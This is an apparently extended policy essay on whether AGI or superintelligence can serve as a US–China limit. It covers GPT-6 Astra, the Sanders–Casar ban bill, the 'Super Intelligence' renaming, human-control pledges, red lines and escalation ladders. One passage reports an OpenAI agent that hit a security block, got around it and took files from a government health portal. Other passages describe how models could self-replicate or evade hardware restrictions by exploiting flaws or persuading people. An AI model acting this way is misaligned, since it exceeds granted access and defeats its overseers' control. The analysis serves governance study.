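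OpenAI and Microsoft had a strong practical reason to define AGI, because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on it. The Information reported in 2024 that the two companies had agreed on a financial test, under which OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profit. An auditor could check that more easily than any of the other definitions, but it measures commercial success, and a very dangerous system might earn nothing. In October 2025, the companies announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, but they did not publish a test for the panel to apply. In April 2026, they announced that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would run through 2030 regardless of its technical progress, so the payments now depend on a date rather than on whether OpenAI has reached AGI.

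All these definitions require someone to choose the tasks, the people to compare the system with, and how many of the tasks it must do as well as they do. Suppose testers try a model on 100 kinds of mental work, and it beats a typical professional at 70 of them and the best professional at 20. The model is AGI if it must beat typical professionals at most of the tasks, but not if it must beat them at nearly all the tasks or beat the best professionals at most. If it only has to beat the best professionals at "a broad range" of tasks, 20 might be enough.

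### Is GPT-6 Astra AGI?

This became a practical question when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. At a press briefing, OpenAI president Greg Brockman was asked whether the model could mark the arrival of AGI. He replied, "I think it might be about this model," according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing," according to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Android Authority noted that OpenAI was not officially calling the model AGI, and ACS, an Australian association for technology professionals, reported that AI experts disputed Brockman's claim.

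The definitions give different answers for the same model.

| Definition | What it requires | Does GPT-6 Astra meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | Probably not, if physical work counts |
| *Levels of AGI*, Emerging | Matching unskilled people at a wide range of mental tasks | Yes |
| *Levels of AGI*, Competent | Matching the median skilled adult at most such tasks | Probably, but it depends on the tasks |
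| *A Definition of AGI* | Full marks on all ten abilities | Not if its long-term memory is like GPT-5's |
| Microsoft–OpenAI panel, 2025 | A declaration by OpenAI that experts then verify | No, since OpenAI made no formal declaration |

The "probably" in the third row is a judgment. OpenAI showed Astra formatting a legal contract and building a 3D game, and said it could lay out a circuit board and draft a tax return. Skilled adults get paid for these tasks, but OpenAI chose the demonstrations, and Axios cautioned that the model's reliability in real work remained to be seen. The evidence from unfamiliar games is stronger. On OpenAI's launch page, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize wrote that Astra had beaten the human baseline for efficiency on 96 percent of the levels in ARC-AGI-3. But its score on that test depended heavily on how testers set it up.

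Brockman risked nothing by calling Astra AGI, and the remark may have helped sales. If a treaty had banned AGI, he would have been admitting a violation, and OpenAI's lawyers would presumably have pointed out the many things the model still could not do.

A treaty threshold based on AGI could also take effect too late. OpenAI slowed Astra's release to do more safety testing after finding that its cyber abilities could reach the "critical" level. At the time, people were still arguing about whether the model was generally intelligent. A government that waited for agreement on AGI would have acted too late to address this danger.

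For now, it is easier to tell whether a system is superintelligent, at least in the usual sense of AI far beyond the best humans. Astra is not, since it failed, for example, to solve any of the elite challenges in the cybersecurity tests described earlier. But a threshold at superintelligence would come even later than one at AGI, perhaps too late for a country that discovered a breach to respond effectively.

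### Does a vague word make a useless rule?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AGI Is Not a Milestone* (2025) that AI will not have sudden effects when it reaches any particular capability threshold. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which undeniably worked when the Manhattan Project first tested it and affected the war almost immediately. They expect the effects of AI to depend on how quickly businesses and other institutions adopt it, a process that could take decades. If AGI is defined by its effects, people can therefore recognize it only in retrospect. They may recognize it sooner under a definition based on test results, but an announcement that AI had met that definition would not be enough for a government to decide what to do.

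Events in 2026 count against part of this argument. A weakness in encryption can be dangerous as soon as one attacker can use it, even if businesses have not reorganized. But the same events support its conclusion. The cryptographic discoveries alarmed the US government whether or not the models behind them were AGI, and deciding whether they were would not have helped anyone choose which encryption to replace.

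A defender of these terms could reply that people keep many rules they have never defined exactly. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to put nuclear weapons in orbit, but governments have never agreed on whether space begins at about 80 kilometers, at 100, or somewhere else. No country is known to have broken the ban. Schelling's experiments also suggest that a word can become a focal point just because someone has proposed it. If enough people in both countries came to think of superintelligence as something nobody may build, leaders might hesitate to build anything that looked close to it.

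The space example works because hardly anything operates in the disputed zone between 80 and 100 kilometers for long enough to cause an argument. Ordinary aircraft fly far below it, and satellites cannot stay up for long even at 100 kilometers. By contrast, frontier AI models are now in the disputed zone for AGI, and developers release new ones every few months, giving rivals another chance to disagree each time.

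A vague term might still restrain what governments and companies say they are trying to do. Meta named a division Superintelligence Labs in 2025, and a norm against seeking superintelligence would have made that name embarrassing. But a developer can rename a division and continue the same research.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

On the day OpenAI released Astra, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. He and Representative Greg Casar presented the bill on September 23, but it has not become law.

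Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines artificial superintelligence as a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. A system would also count if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

Because the bill's definition of superintelligence includes the word "match", it covers what most people call AGI, which is AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks. "A broad range" may also be easier to satisfy than "most". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) blurred the distinction between matching and exceeding people. It described the bill as banning AI that "exceeds" human cognition, then explained that superintelligence usually means something beyond AGI. GPT-6 Astra is not a superintelligence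 in that usual sense, but a prosecutor could make a reasonable case that it is one under the bill.

The bill's other prohibitions apply more directly to current systems. Writing in Reason, a libertarian magazine, Del Schlangen points out that the bill would also ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six of these characteristics, and any one is enough for a system to be banned. The first is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Another is the capacity to get around restrictions to hack into computers. When the sponsors introduced the bill, they said that today's models can do both, including automating research to build smarter AI. Schlangen concludes that, by the sponsors' own description, the bill would outlaw models that leading companies already have.

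The sponsors may want the bill to cover existing models, since they also want to pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems. But if current models are already over the line, the United States and China can't agree to stop before it. Both countries would have to go back and agree on how far. A Chinese official might also notice that the United States, as the leader, would have more to give up, and ask why it proposed the line only after crossing it.

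The penalties make it important to know in advance what a model can do. An individual could face up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. According to Schlangen, reckless violations would count as well as deliberate ones. But unlike a bomb builder, an engineer may not learn what a model can do until after it is built, and the phrase about easy modification would make the engineer responsible for abilities that someone else might bring out.

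Within one country, institutions can make up for vague wording. The proposed department would issue rules, courts would hear disputes, and Congress could amend the law. The bill would also direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence, but no such court would settle disputes over those agreements. China would interpret "a broad range" for itself and would have no reason to accept an American judge's interpretation.

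### Counting something else

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose leaders believe superintelligence would probably kill everyone, has drafted an agreement that largely avoids this problem. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Inspectors would check measurable proxies, such as the computing power used to train a model and the number of advanced chips in one place, so they would not have to recognize superintelligence itself. Countries would have to put any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips under monitoring.

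Two inspectors who distrust each other can both count chips before anyone trains a model. A data center with thousands of chips is also much harder to hide than a test result.

The limits are still only a proxy for dangerous capability. They would stop many harmless projects that need a lot of computing power. They might also miss a dangerous project if researchers achieved the same capability with less computing power, which is why the draft would also restrict some AI research. The threshold of 16 chips is arbitrary, since 15 or 20 would serve about as well, so it would need counting rules and inspectors, as New START's limits did.

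In this design, the term "superintelligence" is used to justify the inspections, while enforcement relies on the numbers. The term can be imprecise as long as it continues to mean something that both governments want to avoid.

### How all AI became "Super Intelligence"

In September 2026, the US government began using "superintelligence" as a name for AI. President Trump told the UN General Assembly on September 22 that he would use the word because "artificial" made AI sound fake. He added, "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," and Roll Call reports that he promised to keep the American lead over China. *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026), an article in the trade publication Defense One, noted that the new name was already a technical term.

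A week later, Trump signed an executive order making "Super Intelligence", or SI, the federal name for AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that Trump had first asked his social media followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super intelligence" won 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes. Six technology leaders, including Brockman and the heads of Google, Anthropic and Meta, also signed the copy that Trump posted.

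*Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, an analysis by the law firm Wiley, explains that agencies must use "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI" in letters, reports, websites and policy documents as far as the law permits. Existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep the old term. The order also adopts the definition of AI already in federal law, which covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments, for objectives that people set. "Super Intelligence" therefore now includes spam filters, because they predict which emails are junk.

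The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days, until November 28, to propose a new statutory definition. As of December 5, no proposed definition appears to be public, though Kratsios may have sent one to the president privately. A narrow definition could make the term meaningful again, but it would be awkward for agencies that had spent two months applying it very broadly.

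California Governor Gavin Newsom rejected the federal renaming of AI and signed his own order on September 30 to keep the term "artificial intelligence" in the state, according to WORLD's *Dueling Trump, Newsom executive orders spar over tech terminology* (2026). He argued that renaming AI neither reduces its risks nor improves its regulation, Carrasco (2026) reports in *Gavin Newsom desafía a Trump*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all headquartered in California, so they now deal with state and federal governments that use different names for AI.

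By the end of that month, "superintelligence" had at least three meanings in American politics.

| Where the word appears | What it covers | Is GPT-6 Astra included? |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute statement | AI far better than all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks | No |
| Sanders–Casar bill | AI that matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks | Arguably |
| Trump's executive order | Everything that federal law calls AI | Yes, along with spam filters |

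### What would China hear?

English speakers can try to distinguish the meanings by writing the federal term as two capitalized words, but this has not worked very well even in English. In *AI by any other name?*, an analysis for privacy professionals, Dickey writes the new federal term as one word, "superintelligence".

Chinese has no capital letters or spaces to mark the difference. *一字不改* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, translated Trump's term as 超级智能. The same four characters are the title of the Chinese edition of *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that did much to spread the idea of AI beyond human control. The article explained that the term covered whatever American law had called AI, but someone who saw only the headline would think the United States had decided to call its AI superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

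In a written treaty, negotiators could deal with this by defining their terms in the first article, in both languages, or by choosing a new word. It does more harm to tacit bargaining, which relies on each side recognizing a limit without a definition. If an American official now said that the United States would not build superintelligence, Chinese officials would have to work out which kind the official meant, since every federal agency is supposed to say it already uses superintelligence. If Trump says that whoever wins superintelligence wins, they cannot tell whether he means a race toward systems far beyond human ability or just a race in AI, and the cautious assumption would be the first.

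The new name has also turned a word for a danger into a word for an American achievement. Eisenhower and Dulles similarly tried to make nuclear weapons sound ordinary in the 1950s, and failed. The renaming may fail too, since a later president could revoke the order and most of the world has no reason to adopt the term. But Eisenhower was arguing against a distinction that people could see in photographs of mushroom clouds. Superintelligence in the older sense does not exist yet, so there is no example to point to when the word becomes confused.

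US political opposition is a bigger obstacle to an agreement than the lack of a definition for AGI or superintelligence. On September 23, Kratsios told the UN Security Council that governments should avoid creating new international bodies that could hold back innovation, and Trump had told the General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. A perfect definition would not have changed either position. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, did call that week for an agreement with China that included basic inspections and safety standards. The two countries could negotiate these without defining either term.

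## Can a limit on acts do what a limit on capability cannot?

Two governments that cannot agree on how capable an AI system is might still agree on what its owners have let it do. This is the argument for limiting discrete acts, which a state or developer either does or does not do. If a general must approve every missile launch today but not tomorrow, people can describe the change without a test score. The limit could stay where it was while capability rose gradually, much as the line against nuclear use did not move when designers made warheads as small as the Davy Crockett's.

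The table judges six candidate acts by the four tests for a line that rivals could keep without an enforcer.

| Act | Is it yes-or-no? | Could a rival see it? | Would a ban cost both sides about the same? | Would a breach leave time to respond? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letting AI decide to use nuclear weapons | Mostly | Almost never | Yes | Only if the rival found out before a launch |
| Launching a major military operation with no human involved | No, because of "major" and "involved" | The operation, but not who decided on it | Unclear | Rarely |
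| Attacking nuclear command systems | An attack is, but an intrusion is not | Probably an attack, often not an intrusion | No, it protects the smaller arsenal more | Perhaps not |
| Publishing the weights of a dangerous model | Publishing is, but "dangerous" is not | Yes | No, Chinese companies publish more | No, since nobody can recall the copies |
| Letting an AI system copy itself without permission | Not quite | Rarely | Roughly | Only if the copies had not spread far |
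| Letting AI systems build better AI systems | No | Rarely | No, the leader gives up more | Uncertain |

None of them passes every test, and the acts that are easiest to see tend to fail in other ways.

### Publishing weights and attacking command systems

A model's weights are the adjustable numbers inside it, and anyone who has them can run the model and alter it. Publishing them is the most visible act in the table, since the purpose is to let strangers download them. But a ban on publishing the weights of "dangerous" models would still require agreement on which capabilities are dangerous, and people may learn what a model can do only after its release. A ban on publishing any weights would be as simple as a ban on gas, but it would also stop the release of many harmless models. It would fall more heavily on Chinese companies, which give away many of their best models, while the leading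 American companies mostly sell access.

An attack that cut a president off from his nuclear forces would also be a definite event. But preparing one requires hidden access to the command network, which a spy would want too. Governments could forbid each other to enter these networks for any reason, as the proposed American red line would do for civilian utilities, but nuclear command networks hold some of a country's most valuable secrets. China also keeps nuclear and conventional missiles together, so Chinese leaders might mistake an American attack on a conventional missile unit's communications for an attack on nuclear command.

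AI agents can also commit acts that no government chose. In an October 2026 program, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV said that an OpenAI agent gathering Australian medical data that June ran into a security block, got around it and entered the data portal of a government health institute. The agent took internal files and tried to write to the server. OpenAI publicly apologized in September. A government that promises to stay out of a rival's networks can control its own hackers, but it may not be able to vouch for every agent its companies run.

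### What have Washington and Beijing said?

The United States and China have made a joint commitment on only the first act in the table. In Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed, in the White House's wording, "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) compares this wording with the statements of 2026. The Chinese version, as reported by CCTV, matches it closely: the two leaders confirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that military uses of AI call for prudence and responsibility.

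Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called human control a "straightforward proposition", according to Bloomberg's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons*. He said the agreement did not arise from any worry that either country was about to hand control to AI. The promise therefore required little sacrifice from either country, and both may have given up something they did not much want, like the armies that did without poison gas.

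The next statement was broader. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) quotes the Chinese foreign ministry's official summary of Xi's meeting with President Trump at the White House on September 24, 2026. According to the summary, Xi told Trump that "AI must be kept under human control." Lonergan thinks this echoes the 2024 agreement, but Xi named no weapon or decision, and the summary attributes the words to him alone. It reports Trump saying only that the two countries should maintain dialogue and strengthen cooperation on AI. A few hours earlier, Trump had posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is."

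Xi also spoke of ensuring "that AI is always under human control" in a speech that July, quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), so the phrase looks more like a standing formula than a concession to Trump. Its meaning is also loose. DigiChina's *Forum* points out that "control" in Chinese AI policy can refer to political control or to cybersecurity, among other things. A chatbot that reliably avoids subjects the Communist Party dislikes might be under control in the political sense and still be easy to hack.

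The most specific claim came from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on November 20, 2026, the day after a meeting in Shenzhen. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", using the administration's new name for AI. He added that it "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions." *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Reuters, in AsiaOne, 2026) also quotes him as saying in the interview that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

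China's official account contains no such agreement. In the Chinese-language readout from Xinhua, the state news agency, Xi says the two countries should communicate more, guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control. Trump calls for cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". Neither leader mentions military AI. The same day, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) contrasted their positions and reported Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation. More than a week later, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

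| Date | Whose words | What people must do | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | The White House, with a matching Chinese version | "Maintain human control" | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| September 2026 | Xi, in the Chinese readout | Keep it "under human control" | AI in general |
| November 19, 2026 | Xi, in the Chinese readout | Always keep it under human control | AI in general |
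| November 20, 2026 | Bessent | "Always be involved" | "Any military decisions" that AI makes |
| November 20, 2026 | Bessent, in the same interview | Be involved | Launching a "major military operation" |

Only the American side has publicly described this limit. Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described. Official summaries leave things out, and China does not appear to have publicly denied it. But without an enforcer, a limit between rivals depends on each knowing that the other recognizes it. If the United States accused China of a breach, China could truthfully reply that it had never published such a commitment.

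The human role also weakened between the nuclear agreement and Bessent's account. Someone who can stop an attack has some control over it, whereas someone who typed in the list of targets the day before was involved but may have no way to stop it.

### What would count as a breach?

The answer depends on which of Bessent's sentences is the rule. Since 1980, American warships have carried the Phalanx, a gun that can detect an incoming missile and fire at it without a person approving the shot. Chinese warships carry similar guns. If aiming such a gun counts as AI making a military decision, both countries were already in breach when their leaders met. If the rule covers only major operations, the guns are allowed, but the two governments have to agree on what counts as major. Ten drones sent to look at a ship probably would not count and a thousand sent to sink a fleet would, but many operations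 fall between the two.

The 2024 wording is much better, because any use of a nuclear weapon is major and governments already treat the decision as separate from all others. But a person can formally keep the decision while contributing less and less to it. Suppose an AI warning system reports incoming missiles, recommends one response and gives the president four minutes to accept or refuse. As the system improves, the president stops consulting advisers and the four minutes become one. The president can still refuse, so there is no point at which anyone formally hands over the decision.

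Something similar has reportedly happened when less was at stake. CCTV, citing CNN, described an American patrol that prepared to board a merchant ship because an intelligence report had identified nuclear material on board. Just before the operation, an officer looked into the report and found that the analyst had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. CCTV had an obvious interest in a story that embarrassed the US military, but the case is still useful because humans were involved throughout and did not know they were acting on a chatbot's output until one of them caught the mistake.

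Outsiders would struggle to detect even a plain breach. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to retaliate even if a first strike killed its leaders. The Western public did not learn about it until the early 1990s. According to most accounts, officers in a bunker would still have made the final decision, but a foreign government had no way to check whether they were there. Inspecting software in a nuclear command center would be harder still, because an inspector who understood it well enough to check the rule might also learn how to attack the system. Lonergan notes that the dialogue and incident channel the two countries agreed to in September have no means of verification or enforcement.

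The nuclear limit could hold anyway. Most leaders don't want to give a machine the power to start a war that would destroy their country, so they have a reason to keep the limit whatever their rival does. That reason would be weakest in a crisis, if they feared that an attack would leave nobody alive to order retaliation. The Soviet Union built Perimeter because of that fear.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

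In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree on international prohibitions with robust enforcement by the end of 2026. With less than four weeks left, governments have not agreed on any such prohibitions.

The call was short, and its organizers gave examples of possible red lines in an accompanying Q&A. These red lines would prohibit giving AI nuclear launch authority, using AI for mass surveillance, and deploying systems that pose as humans or help people develop weapons of mass destruction. They would also prohibit developing systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorization.

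One critic objected that hardly any of these were red lines. He took a red line to be a clear point that triggers a drastic response, and thought the examples were just bad things AI might do. He said that governments already used AI for mass surveillance, that many systems impersonated people, and that some models arguably helped with weapons of mass destruction. He made up three more examples, including a ban on AI that takes water from towns with shortages, and saw no difference in form between them and the organizers' examples. He also worried that people had signed the call with very different prohibitions in mind.

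An organizer replied that the call was a first step and that finding the best lines would come next. He accepted that some examples had gray areas, but he did not think governments needed to find a natural threshold before setting a limit. He argued that regulators in aviation and nuclear power might accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year, and that having a limit mattered more than whether the number had one zero more or fewer. He said a technical body could define the AI limits and update them as the science changed.

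This reply works well for regulation but less well for rivals. An airline accepts an arbitrary number because a regulator can ground its planes. If the United States preferred 1 in 10,000 and China preferred 1 in 1,000, no regulator could force either to accept the other's number, and each might suspect the other of choosing a number to suit its own companies. The critic's objection is strongest for a tacit limit, which both sides must be able to recognize before any technical body has met.

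Self-replication is an example of an act that sounds definite but is a matter of degree. To copy itself in a way that matters, an AI system has to obtain its own weights, move them to another computer, start the copy and keep it running, which requires a way to pay for computing power. It also has to do this without permission, since a model that helps an engineer make a backup has done nothing wrong. The critic saw no obvious place to draw a line, because models simply keep getting better at tests of the relevant skills.

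A follow-up meeting in London in December 2025 brought together 76 experts from 16 countries, according to *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, a report by The Future Society, one of the groups behind the call. Some made a more practical suggestion, which was to deny advanced models direct access to the hardware they run on and any access to large financial or cloud computing services. A company can know what access it has granted even if it cannot predict what a model will do with it. But participants recognized that a capable model might get around the restriction by exploiting a flaw in its host's systems or persuading a person to act for it. A rival government would probably not find out until copies of the model appeared on someone else's computers.

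### How much human involvement is enough?

Recursive self-improvement, the last act in the table, is the most important and the hardest to define. AI already writes most of the code at the leading labs. A ban on using any AI in AI research would be clear, but the labs have used it for years, and few would stop. Any looser limit has to allow some AI involvement, which raises the same questions as allowing some poison gas in war.

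In 2024, an international group of scientists proposed that no AI system should improve itself or another system without explicit human approval and help. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) took up the idea in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, after a workshop of 20 experts. Their group included researchers from Fudan and Tsinghua universities in China and from American safety organizations, so researchers in both countries share the concern despite the countries' rivalry. They found that the criteria for meaningful approval remained unclear.

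Suppose AI agents propose 1,000 experiments a week and a researcher spends three minutes approving each one, which takes 50 hours. If the agents speed up and propose 10,000, the researcher has 18 seconds for each in the same 50 hours. Every experiment still has explicit human approval, but that approval may mean little. At the London meeting, participants expected governments and companies to claim that superficial oversight was enough because their country had to win the AI race.

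Representative Greg Casar, a sponsor of the bill to ban superintelligence, wants a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. Reason reported in November 2026 that he had called it a priority for the next Congress. Legislators who took this up would have to decide what the ban would cover and could choose from several published proposals.

Some participants at the London meeting wanted an outright ban on AI systems that update their own weights in real time. This was the closest proposal to a yes-or-no rule, because a developer would know whether it had built such a system. However, the ban would miss the ordinary route to self-improvement, in which agents write the code and run the experiments for the next model while their own weights stay fixed. Read literally, it would also cover spam filters that learn from each new message.

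Clymer and colleagues suggested two thresholds. A lab reaches the lower one when giving up AI agents in its software research would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. Suppose a lab has an output of 100, which would fall to 60 without agents or 75 with half the staff. The lab has crossed the threshold, because it would lose 40 by giving up the agents and 25 by laying people off. But it can observe only the 100. Executives would have to estimate the other two numbers, and an inspector would have to trust the estimates. The result could also be misleading. If a shortage of chips limited the lab's output, losing half the staff might reduce that output only a little, and the lab would cross the threshold with only modest help from AI.

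Clymer and colleagues set their higher threshold at the point where AI agents can improve quickly, for example within a year, until they are able to kill tens of millions of people or disrupt key government institutions. The agents would have to be able to do this with little human help and less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training. This threshold is a forecast about capability rather than a limit on an act, and no one could safely test it directly. The paper calls both of its thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", which seems right. Researchers in two countries can use them to discuss the same danger, but an official could not use them to determine whether the other country had broken a promise.

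The organizer of the Global Call pointed to a threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for dangerous capabilities. The framework treats self-improvement as critical if AI produces a superhuman research scientist, or if for several months it makes a new generation of models possible in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI promised to halt development at that point until it had specified adequate safeguards. This threshold is more measurable than "meaningful approval", but it is still a limit on the speed of progress. METR, measuring from a different baseline, could narrow Anthropic's speedup only to between 1.3 and 3 times, even with confidential data. Two governments trying to tell a fourfold speedup from a fivefold one would have at least as much trouble.

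The London participants reached much the same view. They noted that self-improvement had already begun and was continuous, so any limit on it would be technically and politically contentious. They also thought that a universal limit would need coordination between the United States and China. The country with the better automated AI researchers would have more to give up, just as those systems were becoming useful.

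### The capability keeps growing

Even a clear and visible limit on an act does not restrict the capability for that act. Suppose an air force follows a rule that an officer must press a button before aircraft leave on a raid, but builds a system that can find the targets, plan the raid and fly it. Each year the system improves and the officer contributes less, until removing the button would take an afternoon and make the raid much faster. A rival would have had years to watch the system develop, but would get almost no warning before the air force broke the rule.

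In the repeated game described earlier, this growth raises the temptation to break the limit. With the original payoffs of T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, and certain detection, a government had to value next year at least half as much as this year to keep the bargain, a discount factor of 0.5. If better AI raises T to 11, the required discount factor rises to 8/(8 + 2), or 0.8. The act is as clear and visible as before, but fewer governments would be patient enough to refrain from it.

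The limit on nuclear use had this weakness too, yet the two superpowers went from a few bombs to tens of thousands and never used one against each other. As their arsenals grew, so did the damage each could do in retaliation. In the game, suppose T rises to 11 but P, the payoff when both sides go ahead, falls from 1 to −5. The required discount factor is then 8/(8 + 8), or 0.5 again. A growing capability does not undermine a limit on an act if the damage from retaliation grows with it.

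That might be true of autonomous military operations, if both countries had similar systems and either could remove its own button the next day. It is less likely for self-improvement. A country that secretly let AI take over its research would gain better AI from the breach itself, and might use it to find the other side's weaknesses, defend its own networks and widen its lead. By the time the rival found out and lifted its own restrictions, it could be too far behind for its response to do the first country much harm.

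## Can a ladder of many graded steps replace a single line?

If no single line in AI is clear enough, rivals could try using many. An escalation ladder ranks the possible steps in a conflict, called rungs, by severity. A government would respond mildly to a small provocation and more strongly to a larger one, so its response would not depend entirely on a single judgment about where the limit lay.

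The best-known ladder comes from Herman Kahn's 1965 book about nuclear war, *On Escalation*. There are now two kinds of ladder for AI. One grades what a state might do to stop a rival's AI project, and the other grades the precautions a developer takes with its own models.

### Kahn's 44 rungs

Kahn's ladder starts with an "ostensible crisis", in which governments talk of a crisis without quite meaning it, and ends with "spasm or insensate war". He sorted the 44 rungs into seven groups, with a threshold between each group and the next. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Managing Crises in the Information Age* lists them all.

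| Group | Rungs | An example | Threshold above the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subcrisis maneuvering | 1–3 | Solemn and formal declarations | Don't rock the boat |
| Traditional crises | 4–9 | A show of force | Nuclear war is unthinkable |
| Intense crises | 10–20 | A large conventional war | No nuclear use |
| Bizarre crises | 21–25 | A local nuclear war | Central sanctuary |
| Exemplary central attacks | 26–31 | A nuclear attack on property in the enemy's homeland | Central war |
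| Military central wars | 32–38 | An attack on the enemy's nuclear forces | City targeting |
| Civilian central wars | 39–44 | Trading city for city | None |

Kahn also called these six thresholds firebreaks, so his ladder had breaks between groups of steps. He suggested picturing it as a department store with seven floors, with an elevator between them and several options on each. Daniel Post, who teaches at the US Naval War College, told the British magazine Prospect that flying more air sorties is not really escalation, but a sudden Russian attack on NATO supply dumps outside Ukraine would be.

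Kahn's reasons for putting the thresholds where he did were much like Schelling's. Baloogan Campaign Wiki's *Kahn's Escalation Ladder* reproduces extracts that appear to come from the book. In them, he calls the central sanctuary threshold "salient" because it divides an enemy's homeland from everywhere else. He was less sure of the last threshold. The United States had more or less announced that it would spare cities except in reprisal, but he thought this policy was not widely understood or firmly held, even by Americans.

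The ladder's most important threshold, "no nuclear use", oddly comes after rung 20, even though a nuclear weapon already goes off at rung 15, "barely nuclear war", either by accident or in a deliberate use that someone passes off as an accident. Kahn assumed that the other side would probably accept this as a limited episode. He may have been right about a real accident, but a government that wanted to use one small weapon could use that rung as an excuse, which it could not do if the only line were at zero nuclear use.

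### Do rivals climb the same ladder?

A ladder can guide two sides only if they roughly agree on the rungs and their order. Kahn doubted that they would, and drew up a hypothetical Soviet ladder that was quite different from the American one.

Real Russian escalation ladders now exist. Reach (2022) reviews *Escalation and Deescalation of Crises, Armed Conflicts, and Wars*, a Russian book whose authors include a former chief of the General Staff and a former head of military intelligence. Andrei Kokoshin, who cowrote the book, had published a ladder with 10 rungs in 2018. By 2021 he and his coauthors had one with 17.

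Kahn's ladder has almost 30 rungs from the first use of a nuclear weapon upward and only a few for conventional war. The Russian ladder has six rungs for different kinds of conventional war and four for nuclear use. The people who designed it seriously doubt that a nuclear war could stay limited, so they had little reason to divide nuclear use into more steps.

The order of the Russian rungs is also debatable. Using conventional weapons to wreck large cities' services, chemical plants and nuclear power stations is rung 11, while exploding a nuclear weapon over an empty desert is rung 14. The authors concede that the conventional attacks might kill enough people to amount to using weapons of mass destruction. A government that had just lost a nuclear power station would probably not consider the desert explosion three steps worse.

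Still, both ladders separate conventional war from nuclear war, and attacks on military targets from attacks on cities. Kahn relied on firebreaks at these same two divisions. The ladders differ most in how they divide everything else, which suggests that rivals are more likely to agree on a few differences in kind than on a long list of steps.

Even with a shared list, one side might notice a step that the other missed. In 1995, during NATO's air campaign in Bosnia, planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles for one target because they suited the job. Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw the first use of cruise missiles as a major escalation. RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds*, a study of escalation for the US Air Force, uses the case to argue that thresholds exist in people's minds. It adds that governments often do not know their own thresholds. American leaders, for example, could not say in advance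 how they would respond if someone destroyed their satellites.

### Steps too small to notice

The other standard complaint is that a finely divided ladder makes each next step look small. RAND contrasts the American bombing of Japan in the Second World War with the American submarine campaign. Anyone could see that the firebombing of Tokyo and the atomic bombing of Hiroshima had changed the war. The submarines went from sinking few merchant ships to destroying Japan's economy without any single attack that marked the change.

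Governments have also escalated gradually on purpose. In April 1965, President Johnson's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, wrote that the bombing of North Vietnam should continue at a "slowly ascending tempo". According to a later RAND report on how rivals exploit thresholds, the policy assumed that measured pressure would bring a matching reduction in pressure on South Vietnam. It did not, and the bombing went on for more than three years.

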